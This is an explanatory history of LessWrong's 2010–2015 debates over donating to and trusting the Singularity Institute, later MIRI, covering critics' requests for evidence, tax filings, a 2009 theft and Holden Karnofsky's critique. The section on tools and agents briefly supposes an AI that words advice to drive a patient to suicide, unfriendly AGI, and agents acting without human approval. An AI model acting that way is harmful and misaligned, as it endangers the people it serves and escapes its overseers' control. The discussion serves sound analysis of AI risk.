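# LessWrong's disputes over funding and trusting the Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2015

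## The institute, its forum and the doubts of August 2010

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded it in 2000, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 it set up LessWrong, a forum on rationality. Between 2010 and 2015 the forum's readers argued publicly on it about whether the institute deserved their trust and money.

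The institute's staff expected humanity to build a powerful artificial intelligence within decades. They feared that it would by default pursue goals unrelated to human welfare, and they wanted somebody to work out beforehand how to build one whose goals agree with what humans want, which they called Friendly AI. They considered the danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If one counts everyone who might live later, even a tiny reduction in such a risk is worth more than what most charities can achieve. But donors could not observe whether their gifts had reduced the risk.

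By 2010 Michael Vassar was leading the organisation. Yudkowsky was writing a book, and said that he led on technical questions, such as the form of an AI's goals, but did not decide hiring. The institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference named after the predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence. It also ran a Visiting Fellows program, which brought supporters in to work for weeks or months. A Swedish software developer, whose account appears in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, spent five weeks there in 2009 working on the Summit's website and on a project for estimating probabilities about the future. In a February 2011 conversation with GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, the institute described its work as laying the groundwork for a Friendly AI project that might later cost several million dollars a year.

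Many supporters had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's several hundred blog posts on reasoning, which LessWrong's users call the Sequences. The forum and the charity were hard to separate. Users debating *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* (2011) pointed out that posts on LessWrong asked for donations, that the two sites linked to each other, and that the institute's pages described the forum as a key venue for recruitment. Other users denied that this made LessWrong the institute's mouthpiece. In either case, the institute was seeking donations from readers it had taught to expect evidence. GiveWell (2010) had already declined in June to call the institute a strong opportunity for donors, but the criticism of August 2010 came from the forum's own users.

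### XiXiDu asks for evidence

Shortly before that year's Summit, a German reader with the forum name XiXiDu posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), whose title uses the institute's initials. He said he lacked the education to judge the institute's case and asked how someone like him could check it.

XiXiDu's main complaint was about the argument's structure. A donor had to accept that superhuman AI was possible, that it would improve itself quickly, that it would be dangerous, and that Yudkowsky's institute was the right body to deal with it. Each estimate rested on others, and XiXiDu could find no data supporting them. He called the result a castle in the air. Uncertainty does compound in such a chain. If ten independent steps are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. He also argued that consistency proves little, since good fiction is consistent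 too.

Another doubt was that donors were giving the institute considerable sums although nobody outside it had reviewed its reasoning. A further doubt was why, if the danger was so great, well-known thinkers on the future of technology, such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, were not using all their influence to warn the public or giving the institute everything they had.

Yudkowsky replied at length, although he was busy preparing for the Summit. He argued that donors should deal with the uncertainty by calculating expected value. They should multiply the good that a further dollar would do if the institute's claims are true by the probability that they are true, then give their whole donation wherever the product is highest. In his view, doubt lowers that figure but is no reason to suspend judgment. XiXiDu asked for the formulas and variables, preferably with values already filled in by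 someone at the institute. This was a fair request, because Yudkowsky had explained how to use the probabilities but had not supplied them.

Yudkowsky had a better answer to the "castle in the air" objection. When another user asked whether every link in the chain was nearly certain, he said that the positive arguments were short: most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed, and most would not be friendly to humans. He said his writings were long because they rebutted counterarguments. This answer shortens the chain considerably if "most possible minds" is a guide to the minds that engineers would actually build. The user rwallace did not grant that, and replied that most possible artificial minds are neither friendly nor unfriendly.

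Yudkowsky said that one should not expect outside review from scientists, because they gain no prestige from working through strangers' long arguments. This explained the lack of review, but donors still had none to rely on. On the silence of famous people, he replied that good reasoning is very rare, and he sent XiXiDu to his essays on quantum mechanics. He thought that anyone who discussed them with clever friends would soon stop treating the friends' disagreement as a sign that they knew something more. Rwallace objected that the institute would do badly in a contest of authority. He named Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher who, by rwallace's account, thought that work on human-level AI should wait for another couple of decades of general progress.

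Much of the case for urgency depends on how fast an AI might improve itself. Yudkowsky responded on this point with a reading list. Its main item was his long debate on the subject with the economist Robin Hanson, which they later collected as a book. The recommendation was fair because readers got both sides, but Hanson argued against a sudden takeoff, so a newcomer who finished the debate would still have had to decide whom to believe.

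XiXiDu thought an organisation asking for money should set out its estimates in one place, not leave them scattered over thousands of posts and comments. Rain, a donor, replied that XiXiDu just wanted a brochure. XiXiDu answered that he was also a donor and already knew the arguments, but wanted something more than arguments. He compared the institute to someone who announces that a particle collider has a 75% chance of destroying the world, and said people would ask what experts unconnected to that person thought. The user wedrifid called that reasonable, but added that nobody can run the experiment and that a careful argument from known physics is also evidence.

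Rain gave for different reasons. He wanted the intelligence the institute was offering, one that could explain morality and save people from pain and death. He saw nobody else attending to the distant future except the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and said he might change his mind if they came out against the institute. He had chosen it by ruling out the alternatives, and he thought it very likely to fail "in their mission in every way". He saved more money than he donated. He said he was only upper middle class, yet had covered more than 3 percent of the institute's operating costs that year. With a budget that small, the institute could see a noticeable drop in funding if a few readers lost confidence.

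### The argument from credibility

During the Summit, a second critic, multifoliaterose, began to post, prompted mainly by XiXiDu's questions. He was a graduate student in pure mathematics who wanted more people to take existential risk seriously. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he argued that the institute made this harder, and his argument did not depend on any of the institute's claims being false.

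According to multifoliaterose, listeners think less of a speaker who makes a large claim they can't verify. Borrowing a comparison from Yvain, another LessWrong author, multifoliaterose suggested that people keep a rough score for everything they meet, much as the forum's users vote posts up and down, and that a bad score for a speaker lowers the score of the speaker's cause. Others who have never heard the speaker then avoid the subject so as not to look foolish by association. The effect is worst when the audience suspects the speaker of seeking status. Someone who is widely disbelieved can therefore increase existential risk by talking about it.

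multifoliaterose gave the example of a video in which Yudkowsky said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility "for seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the task of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up. multifoliaterose thought people would easily hear this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work mattered more than that of almost anybody alive. He believed such statements had done enough damage to make donating to the institute harmful on balance.

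His advice to donors did not depend on that belief. He wrote that even if donations did some good, donors would do more good by withholding their money and telling the institute they would donate once it required its staff to be careful with claims that outsiders find incredible.

Carl Shulman, a Visiting Fellow, accepted that the danger was real. He thought the institute had both helped and harmed the cause's reputation, but that the net effect was positive. Vassar's position is known only from multifoliaterose, who reported their correspondence and warned that he might have misunderstood it. According to that report, Vassar thought people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting. Yudkowsky was milder in the comments. He said he would rather have a few very good allies than many lukewarm ones, though he cared about the larger number because the few would come from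 it. multifoliaterose replied that politicians matter to existential risk, and that few members of Congress would pass Yudkowsky's test.

Several users objected to the remedy. One said that Yudkowsky was persuasive because he answered awkward questions directly, and that audiences notice evasion. Yudkowsky was glad somebody appreciated this. Another user asked what Yudkowsky was supposed to say if a potential donor wanted to know whether the institute's work was more valuable than other people's. SarahC thought the problem went beyond public relations, because the institute's claims did not face the hard criticism that epidemic researchers' claims get from peer review and government grant applications before the public hears them. orthonormal pointed out that anyone who mainly wanted an academically respectable account of existential risk could fund the Future of Humanity Institute.

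The evidence on the central question was thin. multifoliaterose reported the reactions of fellow students, and another user listed some hostile comments from academics, but one commenter had become interested in the subject only because Yudkowsky's essays impressed him. The video with the meteorite remark had about 500 views, and multifoliaterose agreed that the example was more vivid than influential. LessWrong was also a poor place to settle the question, because most of the people Yudkowsky had put off were not reading it. Several commenters, however, said that their own trust had suffered from a recent moderation dispute, in which Yudkowsky deleted a post by the user Roko and banned its topic. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes a later statement in which he called his reaction foolish.

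### From public relations to accountability

Three more posts followed within a week. On August 17 multifoliaterose separated two claims he took the institute to be making. The first was that work on AI was the best way for an organisation like it to prevent a global catastrophe, and the second was that giving to the institute was the most cost-effective way for donors to reduce existential risk. He argued that the first claim needed a numerical comparison between AI and other dangers, and he knew of none that the institute had published.

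Shulman gave part of an answer. He argued that research on engineered diseases gets money because lesser outbreaks kill people, and that measures against nuclear war get it because even an ordinary nuclear war would be terrible. AI posed hardly any lesser danger that would attract funds, so extra money might go further there. This is a good reason to expect that AI risk was neglected, but it is not the comparison that multifoliaterose wanted.

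*The Importance of Self-Doubt*, on August 19, focused on Yudkowsky personally, which multifoliaterose soon regretted. The last post, on August 21, changed the subject of the dispute to transparency and accountability. Multifoliaterose argued that charities deceive themselves easily, so donors should think poorly of any charity that does not open itself to inspection. He asked the institute to publish a list of its mistakes, as GiveWell did. In the meantime, he recommended a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets a donor contribute now and recommend grants later. Donors could keep their money there until an existential-risk charity met the standard.

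Yvain answered that the charge was vague. He said that almost no charity besides GiveWell published its mistakes, and that anyone could watch the Summit talks online. He allowed that the institute could do somewhat better with its financial records, but argued that basic research, until it succeeds, has nothing to count comparable to the cases a tuberculosis charity prevents. He conceded that the institute looked like a bad charity by the usual outward signs, but he was persuaded by inside knowledge from the essays and from years of dealing with its staff. He also thought that even a small probability of preventing a catastrophe justified attention.

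Yvain could rely on that defence because of his years of acquaintance. XiXiDu and others like him had no such acquaintance and would have needed the transparency instead. When pressed for specifics, multifoliaterose said that he wanted a real argument for putting AI first, and staff who engaged with critics as readily as GiveWell's did. He acknowledged some progress, saying that Vassar had corresponded with him at length and that another staff member had thanked him privately and promised that the institute would address his points.

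By October he had changed his mind on many points. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (2010) he listed eight mistakes of his own, including starting during the Summit, when the staff had no time to reply, criticising without giving credit, and not showing his drafts to anyone on the other side. Long conversations with Shulman afterwards revealed "crucial misconceptions". He had not known of some of the institute's activities, which he now judged valuable, and had read some of its policies too harshly. He also explained that he had started with a low opinion of charities in general, so he had not meant to single this one out. By default, he assumed that a gift to a charity that was not transparent did only a little good, far less than a gift to the best transparent ones.

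Although he withdrew his verdict on donating, he still had very little confidence that Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer colleagues could build a Friendly AI by themselves. He regretted only that he had said so without giving his reasons. In February 2014 he added notes to the old posts. In the note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he called his 2010 picture of the institute somewhat unrepresentative and his concerns legitimate but less important than he had thought. He wrote that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI, and credited the institute with part of the change.

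XiXiDu kept criticising for longer. He eventually wrote *Breaking the vicious cycle* to get out of what had become a flame war, and he later expressed regret for having collected Yudkowsky's quotations one-sidedly. In the winter after the first dispute, however, his requests were practical, and the institute had begun to act on one of them. Kaj, a former Visiting Fellow, wrote in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, an appeal for donations in late 2010, that the institute was at last starting to produce papers in earnest. But in March 2011 a commenter could find no peer-reviewed article among the accomplishments on the institute's website, after ten years of work. That month XiXiDu proposed that the institute ask or pay independent experts for a review, explain openly what it needed more money for, and make its finances easy to find.

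## Brandon Reinhart's reading of the tax filings and the 2009 theft

A month after XiXiDu asked the institute to make its finances easy to find, another reader, Brandon Reinhart, looked them up. He had no connection with the institute and had never given it money. He had promised on LessWrong to pay for one person's place at a short rationality camp, and he was wondering whether to give more. Gwern, a forum regular, had just used the example of the Girl Scouts to show that anyone could study a charity through its Form 990s, the public annual returns that American charities file with the tax authority.

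Reinhart downloaded the institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. On April 25 he posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), asked readers to check it, and listed his corrections at the top by date. The finished study, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), followed within about a week.

The worst mistake in the draft concerned Yudkowsky's pay. The institute's 2009 return listed his compensation as $95,550. It also listed $83,934 for a project that included his finished posts on reasoning, and Reinhart mistook this for a second payment to him, bringing the total to about $180,000. One reader called that sum ludicrous, and another called the payment the worst thing they had ever learned about the institute. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his ordinary salary. Reinhart then realised that he had counted some money twice, apologised, and corrected the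 text the same day. A reader who had believed the figure gave the institute $10, partly to punish himself for his bias.

### The accounts to 2010

Leaving out the theft, which he treated separately, Reinhart found that the institute had taken in more than it spent every year except 2008, when it seemed to be using up savings from 2007. In the draft he noted that the institute's assets would have grown again in 2009 without the theft.

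The institute did not have enough in reserve to run for a year, and Reinhart advised it to save up a year's spending. He was still waiting for the 2010 return. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity returns, lists 2010 income of $914,898, spending of $644,669 and year-end net assets of $439,831. Those assets were enough for about eight months. Subtracting the year's surplus of $270,229 gives roughly $170,000 at the start of 2010, or about three months' spending.

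Most of the income came from a few people. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000: $125,000 from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Reinhart had expected many small gifts from enthusiasts. He warned that the institute would have to cut services if it lost any major donor. He thought the range of donors was widening, but for 2010 he relied on the institute's own donor page and on conversations with its members. The 2010 return supports his account of the total, as contributions rose to $756,002 from about $432,000 the year before, but ProPublica's summary does not show how many people gave.

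Reinhart had also assumed that the Singularity Summit lost money. It had been free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. He wrote in the draft that it roughly broke even, and in the final study that it made a surplus in 2010. He cannot have taken the surplus from the tax returns, because the last one he used was for 2009. If he was right, the institute's main public event was not taking money from its other work.

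Officers' pay jumped in 2006, when donations also rose sharply, and then fell for several years while donations kept growing. Reinhart counted this in the institute's favour. Executive pay later rose again, from $201,200 in 2010 to $293,547 in 2011, according to ProPublica. Vassar received about $52,000 in 2009, which one commenter thought too little for New York or San Francisco.

Yudkowsky's reported pay of $95,550 was well above the $70,000 Reinhart had guessed. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company, Paychex, had mistakenly paid his January 2010 salary in the 2009 tax year. The figure would then cover thirteen months, at $7,350 a month or $88,200 a year. He remembered a salary of about $84,000, so the error accounts for most of the difference between that and the reported figure. Reinhart pointed out that the 2010 return should show a month's less pay. ProPublica's summary of that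 return can't confirm this because it gives only the total for all executives.

Reinhart thought Yudkowsky's salary was reasonable because a software developer could earn more in private industry. One reader suggested testing this by having Yudkowsky work half his time for an ordinary employer. Others objected that the institute was not paying him to write ordinary software, so his earnings as a programmer would not show whether his research was worth the money. This good objection also counts against Reinhart's comparison. Yudkowsky defended the salary by saying that the institute's mission depended on him and that on a lower income he would have to spend time and energy getting by. Whether that justifies the salary depends on the value of his work, which the tax filings don't show.

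Some readers asked why the institute stayed in such an expensive area, and Reinhart suggested moving somewhere cheaper. One commenter responded by pointing to the Wikimedia Foundation, which began to receive multi-million-dollar gifts a year or two after moving from Florida to San Francisco.

### A gap of $70,179

Reinhart also checked whether the balances in the returns agreed from one year to the next. A charity's closing balance should equal its opening balance plus income minus spending, and the next year's return should start from the same figure. The sum for the end of 2005 came to $165,284, but the institute opened its 2006 return with $95,105, which is $70,179 less.

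He found a likely cause in the 2005 return. In Part III of the form, where charities describe their programs, the institute listed one item as costing about $72,000. Reinhart thought it had not included all of this in the expenses in Part II. If so, the 2005 closing balance would be too high by the amount left out, and the lower figure in the 2006 return would be correct.

Reinhart concluded that no money was missing, and added that later returns continued from the expected values. The close match between $72,000 and $70,179 supports his conclusion. The later returns are weaker evidence, because the balances would also have continued normally if somebody had taken the money and the institute had written it off. In the draft, he asked someone else to verify his explanation. Gwern, who had skimmed the returns before, noticed no mistake in the draft apart from the one about pay.

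### The theft

In the same 2009 return, the institute reported losing $118,803 through "misappropriation of assets" by a contractor. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, later used the theft as evidence against the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The loss equaled about 22 percent of the institute's 2009 budget, which he put at $541,080, and more than two-thirds of the roughly $170,000 it had left at the start of 2010.

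Vassar had emailed supporters about the theft in December 2009. One reader remembered the email but was unsure whether it went only to donors or also to newsletter subscribers. According to this reader, Vassar wrote that someone had taken advantage of the institute's trust, explained that he had to limit what he said while legal action was pending, and invited people to write to him with questions. Police made an arrest that month on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. An early report put the loss at $51,000, less than half the final figure, and a commenter inferred that the institute had discovered the rest later.

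Readers of Reinhart's draft asked whether the institute had recovered the money and whether it still gave contractors access to such large sums. One commenter said that, as far as they knew, the case was in criminal court and most of the money was still missing. The commenter added that the contractor had needed access to the accounts for the job, but that the institute had not controlled that access well enough. By then board members could monitor the accounts online and reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings.

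One critic asked for a copy of the civil complaint. On learning that the case was criminal, the critic asked instead for the police report and the contractor's name and contract, and suspected the institute of suppressing the details because they were embarrassing. Someone asked why a charity concerned with one kind of risk should be embarrassed to fall victim to another. The critic answered that if the institute really was reducing the danger to humanity, losing this much money had increased that danger. The institute also taught a way of thinking that was supposed to help with everyday problems, such as protecting a bank account. The open criminal case was a good reason not to publish a private person's name, but a weaker reason to leave donors unsure which safeguards had failed.

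Another commenter was more worried that if somebody could steal the institute's money, somebody might one day steal its AI code. Someone replied that one failure of internal controls is some evidence of later ones, but that Yudkowsky's AI work was separate from activities such as the Summit, and that people usually accused him of being too secretive about it.

In July 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, gave a fuller public account in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He wrote that two former employees had stolen the money, although the return had mentioned only a contractor. Earlier that year the institute had won stipulated judgments, on terms agreed by the parties, that required both former employees to repay the money in full. It had so far recovered "several thousand dollars", less than a tenth of the loss. Muehlhauser added that the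 institute's financial controls were now much better.

In 2012 a commenter who knew of a charity that had lost more to theft and told nobody suggested that the institute was suffering for its honesty. Yudkowsky said that the board had expected reporting the theft to do harm and had discussed this before going ahead. The board did not want a secret that others could expose, and thought it owed donors honesty. He had also read that a typical embezzler goes through many charities before one accepts the embarrassment of reporting and prosecuting. Another user replied that disclosing only part of the story had probably made things worse, since outsiders had to guess what had happened and what the institute had done about it.

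### The missing audit

The user RobertLumley described the theft to a friend who was studying accounting. The friend immediately asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's statements. As far as the two could find, none did, and the friend said he would never donate to such an organisation.

Muehlhauser confirmed that there was no audit. He said that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but that the institute needed a bookkeeper to put its records in order before anyone could audit them, and that all of this cost money. He believed, but was not certain, that many charities of its size went without an audit, and he offered to reserve donations for one if donors asked. Yudkowsky said that charities normally begin outside audits when donations reach $2 million a year, and that the institute had recently passed an audit by the tax authority. According to another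 comment, the $2 million threshold was a California rule, and the tax authority's audit, which covered 2010, was still in progress.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and a first auditor's report for 2016. A review is a lighter check than an audit because the accountant mainly questions staff and looks for figures that seem wrong, rather than testing the records against evidence. Contributions also first exceeded $2 million in 2016, according to ProPublica's figures. The institute therefore seems to have started audits when it had to, rather than sooner in response to the theft.

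### Solvency and usefulness

Provided that the institute had filled them in correctly, the returns were good evidence that it was solvent and was not making its officers rich. Reinhart could not tell from them whether anybody was monitoring the bank accounts. In the same study, he recorded the theft and wrote that the institute appeared to be "managing its cash reserves well".

Reinhart also called the allocation of funds highly efficient, which does not follow from the tax returns, because efficiency depends on what the money achieves. He listed the institute's papers, talks and conferences but did not assess the research. He did argue that the Summit was useful, citing its growing attendance and press coverage, and expected it to make the subject more respectable. One commenter thanked him but would have preferred more analysis of whether the spending did any good.

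Reinhart largely agreed. "Tax documents can only tell us so much," he wrote, and with help from John Salvatier he listed next steps. He wanted to find out what research was under way, whether there was a plan for it, and what the staff would do immediately with more money. He also wanted a way for donors to verify the value of the core research in later years, and he proposed asking GiveWell for advice on how to analyse an organisation.

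GiveWell had interviewed the institute that February. One commenter linked to the transcript and said it had made them less hopeful about the institute. Several others said seeing the accounts had made them more likely to donate. Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged, but still had to settle on an amount his wife would accept.

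## Holden Karnofsky's case against donating in May 2012, and the replies

GiveWell had begun looking into the institute before Reinhart suggested asking it for advice. GiveWell focused on areas such as international aid, but people kept asking about the institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote in a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*, that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He had doubts about the institute but planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

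In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows program, and some of his colleagues. They said the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. They had no immediate plans for more money. Karnofsky concluded that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend them to new donors, and wondered what to tell existing donors. In January 2012 he commented on the old blog post that the staff had since implied they could use more money, but had shown no interest in giving him details.

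The staff had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of their most impressive supporters. Karnofsky debated him by phone and email in May and June 2011, and they published the exchange as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He still thought the institute had enough money for its current work, but he wanted it to expand its search for solutions. The two did not reach agreement. In the exchange, Karnofsky tried out several of the arguments he published a year later.

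Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong in May 2012. He wrote that GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but that the arguments were his own. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, told him that his complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in anything the institute had written. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour.

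### Danger from a Friendly AI

Karnofsky used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built one, that its staff had an apparently airtight argument that the machine's goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought that if the institute then switched the machine on, there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

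Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this. He quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, who compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers prove a system secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. Karnofsky added that the programmers might express their values correctly, only for those values to prove catastrophic. The goals might also be right but the AI's model of the world wrong, in a way that nobody would notice until the AI had already made large changes. His argument rested on the belief that complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and correct their mistakes.

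Yudkowsky answered in June, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety and that most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove. He wrote that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those careful people would miss something. The question is fair, since Karnofsky gave a figure of 90% without deriving it. But Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong, and Karnofsky had objected that there would be a penalty and no chance to experiment first.

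In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added further difficulties, such as the risk that an AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its ideas about what the world consists of. But he argued that not trying would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. He thought the objection held only if somebody could offer a safer alternative, so it depended on Karnofsky's next argument, about tool AI. Karnofsky replied that even if tools were no safer, somebody might yet find a safer approach, and the institute would still be promoting a dangerous one.

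### Tools and agents

Karnofsky called software like Google Maps a tool, and he thought an AGI could work the same way. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool displays that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options, while an agent carries it out. Programmers who can separate the calculation from what follows it can choose to write only the display. Karnofsky believed this was possible with most or all modern software, and that people should picture AGI this way by default.

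Karnofsky argued that a tool AGI would have no wishes of its own and so no reason to deceive anybody. People could use it to study Friendliness and to test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent, which might make all earlier theory of Friendliness useless. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing about tool AGI. Its staff had discussed "Oracle AI", but he took that to mean an AI with goals of its own that people confine and question.

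Karnofsky also answered three replies he had heard in conversation. Some people expected AGI to come from a program rewriting its own code. He answered that the process could end after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. Others worried about what a program might do to collect data. He suggested that it could recommend ways to collect more and let people decide. He gave more weight to the argument that teams would race to build agents to gain power. But he argued that a team that reckless would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop it.

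Yudkowsky thought the plain English description hid the hard parts. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that scored every possible action, which no real program could do for difficult problems. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20, yet they still could not compute the shortest solution to every position. An AGI would have to take shortcuts too, and its plans would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request.

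The user might also be unable to check the plan. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, scientists might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could demand plans that people understand, but then the AI would have to predict how people respond to explanations. Yudkowsky adapted an example from the user Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

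This example does not quite fit Karnofsky's proposal, since he wanted a fixed procedure for displaying results, not one that selected wording for its effect. He made this clearer in the comments with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would use fixed procedures to compute AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about it. People would adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means.

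Yudkowsky replied that nobody could yet write down the goal. AIXI maximises some feature of the data it receives, and nobody had worked out how to make it pursue something in the outside world, even when that world was a very simple simulation. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan understandable, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to approve the plan. An AI that needs approval could still be safer than one that skips it, and Yudkowsky wrote in another comment that he did not completely deny a difference in safety.

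He had a stronger answer to the charge that the institute had neglected tool AI. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading figures in AI had not considered it the obvious solution, and the institute's critics each preferred a different one. Most software also does more than give advice. Cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without asking. Muehlhauser added that people have an incentive to build agents because agents are powerful, so if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. A system administrator said that once a program at work answered questions reliably, the administrator let it act with as little human input as possible.

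Developers have since done this with AI on a large scale. By 2026 many AI models worked as agents that wrote software, ran it and corrected it with little human input. Karnofsky was therefore wrong to expect advanced AI to remain a tool by default, but this doesn't show whether tools would have been safer.

### A scenario with too many conditions

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if the future took a very particular course. He thought its relevance depended heavily on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, people might use them to understand the problem far better than the institute could, or the world might change so much that the institute's theories no longer applied. He had told Tallinn that the work resembled designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who joined the phone call and later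 co-founded Anthropic, had suspected that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were too vague to apply to what actually happened.

Karnofsky thought there might also be a sudden jump to a kind of AGI that did not need a separate theory. He noted that programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so in practice they did not distinguish its intelligence from its friendliness. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Together with his other objections, this led him to think that the institute would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it did have an effect, it would increase the risk.

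Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of a Friendly AI team. Its members would become experts in how mathematical designs affect the things people value, including which research was likely to become obsolete, rather than commit to one theory and hope it stayed relevant. Yudkowsky had argued that both tool AIs and agent AIs would require such experts.

Muehlhauser also denied that the case required a sudden jump. He reduced the case to four claims: machines will eventually perform most tasks, they will not necessarily do what people like, research can improve the odds, and people should begin that research now. He added that a fast change was possible even without self-improvement, because if the hardware was ready before the software, people could go from one autonomous AI to ten billion by copying it.

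All four claims still have to be true, but each is much broader than the scenario Karnofsky attacked, so they are a good answer to the charge that the danger depends on a long list of details. They are a weaker defence of the institute, because they support research on AI risk by anybody. Karnofsky's own scenario also had several conditions. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn summarised it as the belief that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He gave this less than a 10% chance simply because there were "too many ANDs". Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position, though it captured his main intuitions.

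### Doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky gave great weight to the competence of the institute's staff because their work did not follow a proven model. He thought their arguments were weak, and counted this against them because raising awareness of AI risk was one of their main goals. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He blamed a shortage of money and of capable people willing to accept a charity's salary, and said there were far more objections than the staff had time to answer.

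Karnofsky also expected such important claims to attract more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either man endorsing the institute's specific views, and their Summit talks suggested that they disagreed with those views. Muehlhauser accepted that endorsements were lacking and said that, to his knowledge, the institute had not tried very hard to get any. He was more impressed that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's work.

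A third complaint was that the staff avoided tests that outsiders could judge. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky had suggested that people with unusual insight into AI should be able to produce something valuable in a harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. The staff had replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI might help someone build a dangerous one. Tallinn compared the demand to requiring that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that commercial products would distract from the mission, but accepted that the institute should test itself where it could. He acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute had won more outside recognition for similarly long-term work, which weakens the excuse that such work is hard to judge.

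Karnofsky was especially doubtful about the staff's belief that they were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he thought they didn't prove that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that their author could play. He wanted to see successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. Muehlhauser objected that research had found that rationality only weakly predicts success. Karnofsky maintained that it strongly predicts success among people as privileged as the institute's supporters, and Muehlhauser answered that the studies had looked at privileged Westerners. Muehlhauser still thought his colleagues were more rational than most people, but he admitted that they had often overestimated themselves and that the institute's leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development" in the past.

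Finally, the staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. They wrote for LessWrong and taught rationality, and Yudkowsky was planning popular books. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement to find either. That order is reasonable, but Karnofsky had already pointed out that if the institute's main activity was spreading rationality, it had even more reason to test whether its own staff were rational.

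### Pascal's mugging and withholding money

Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, given what was at stake. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, an argument that a minute probability of an enormous benefit is enough to justify paying. In August 2010, he had explained in the comments on GiveWell's blog post that he would not act on a story that had no serious evidence behind it and whose probability he could describe only as very low. He would, however, pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, since that amounts to one expected death.

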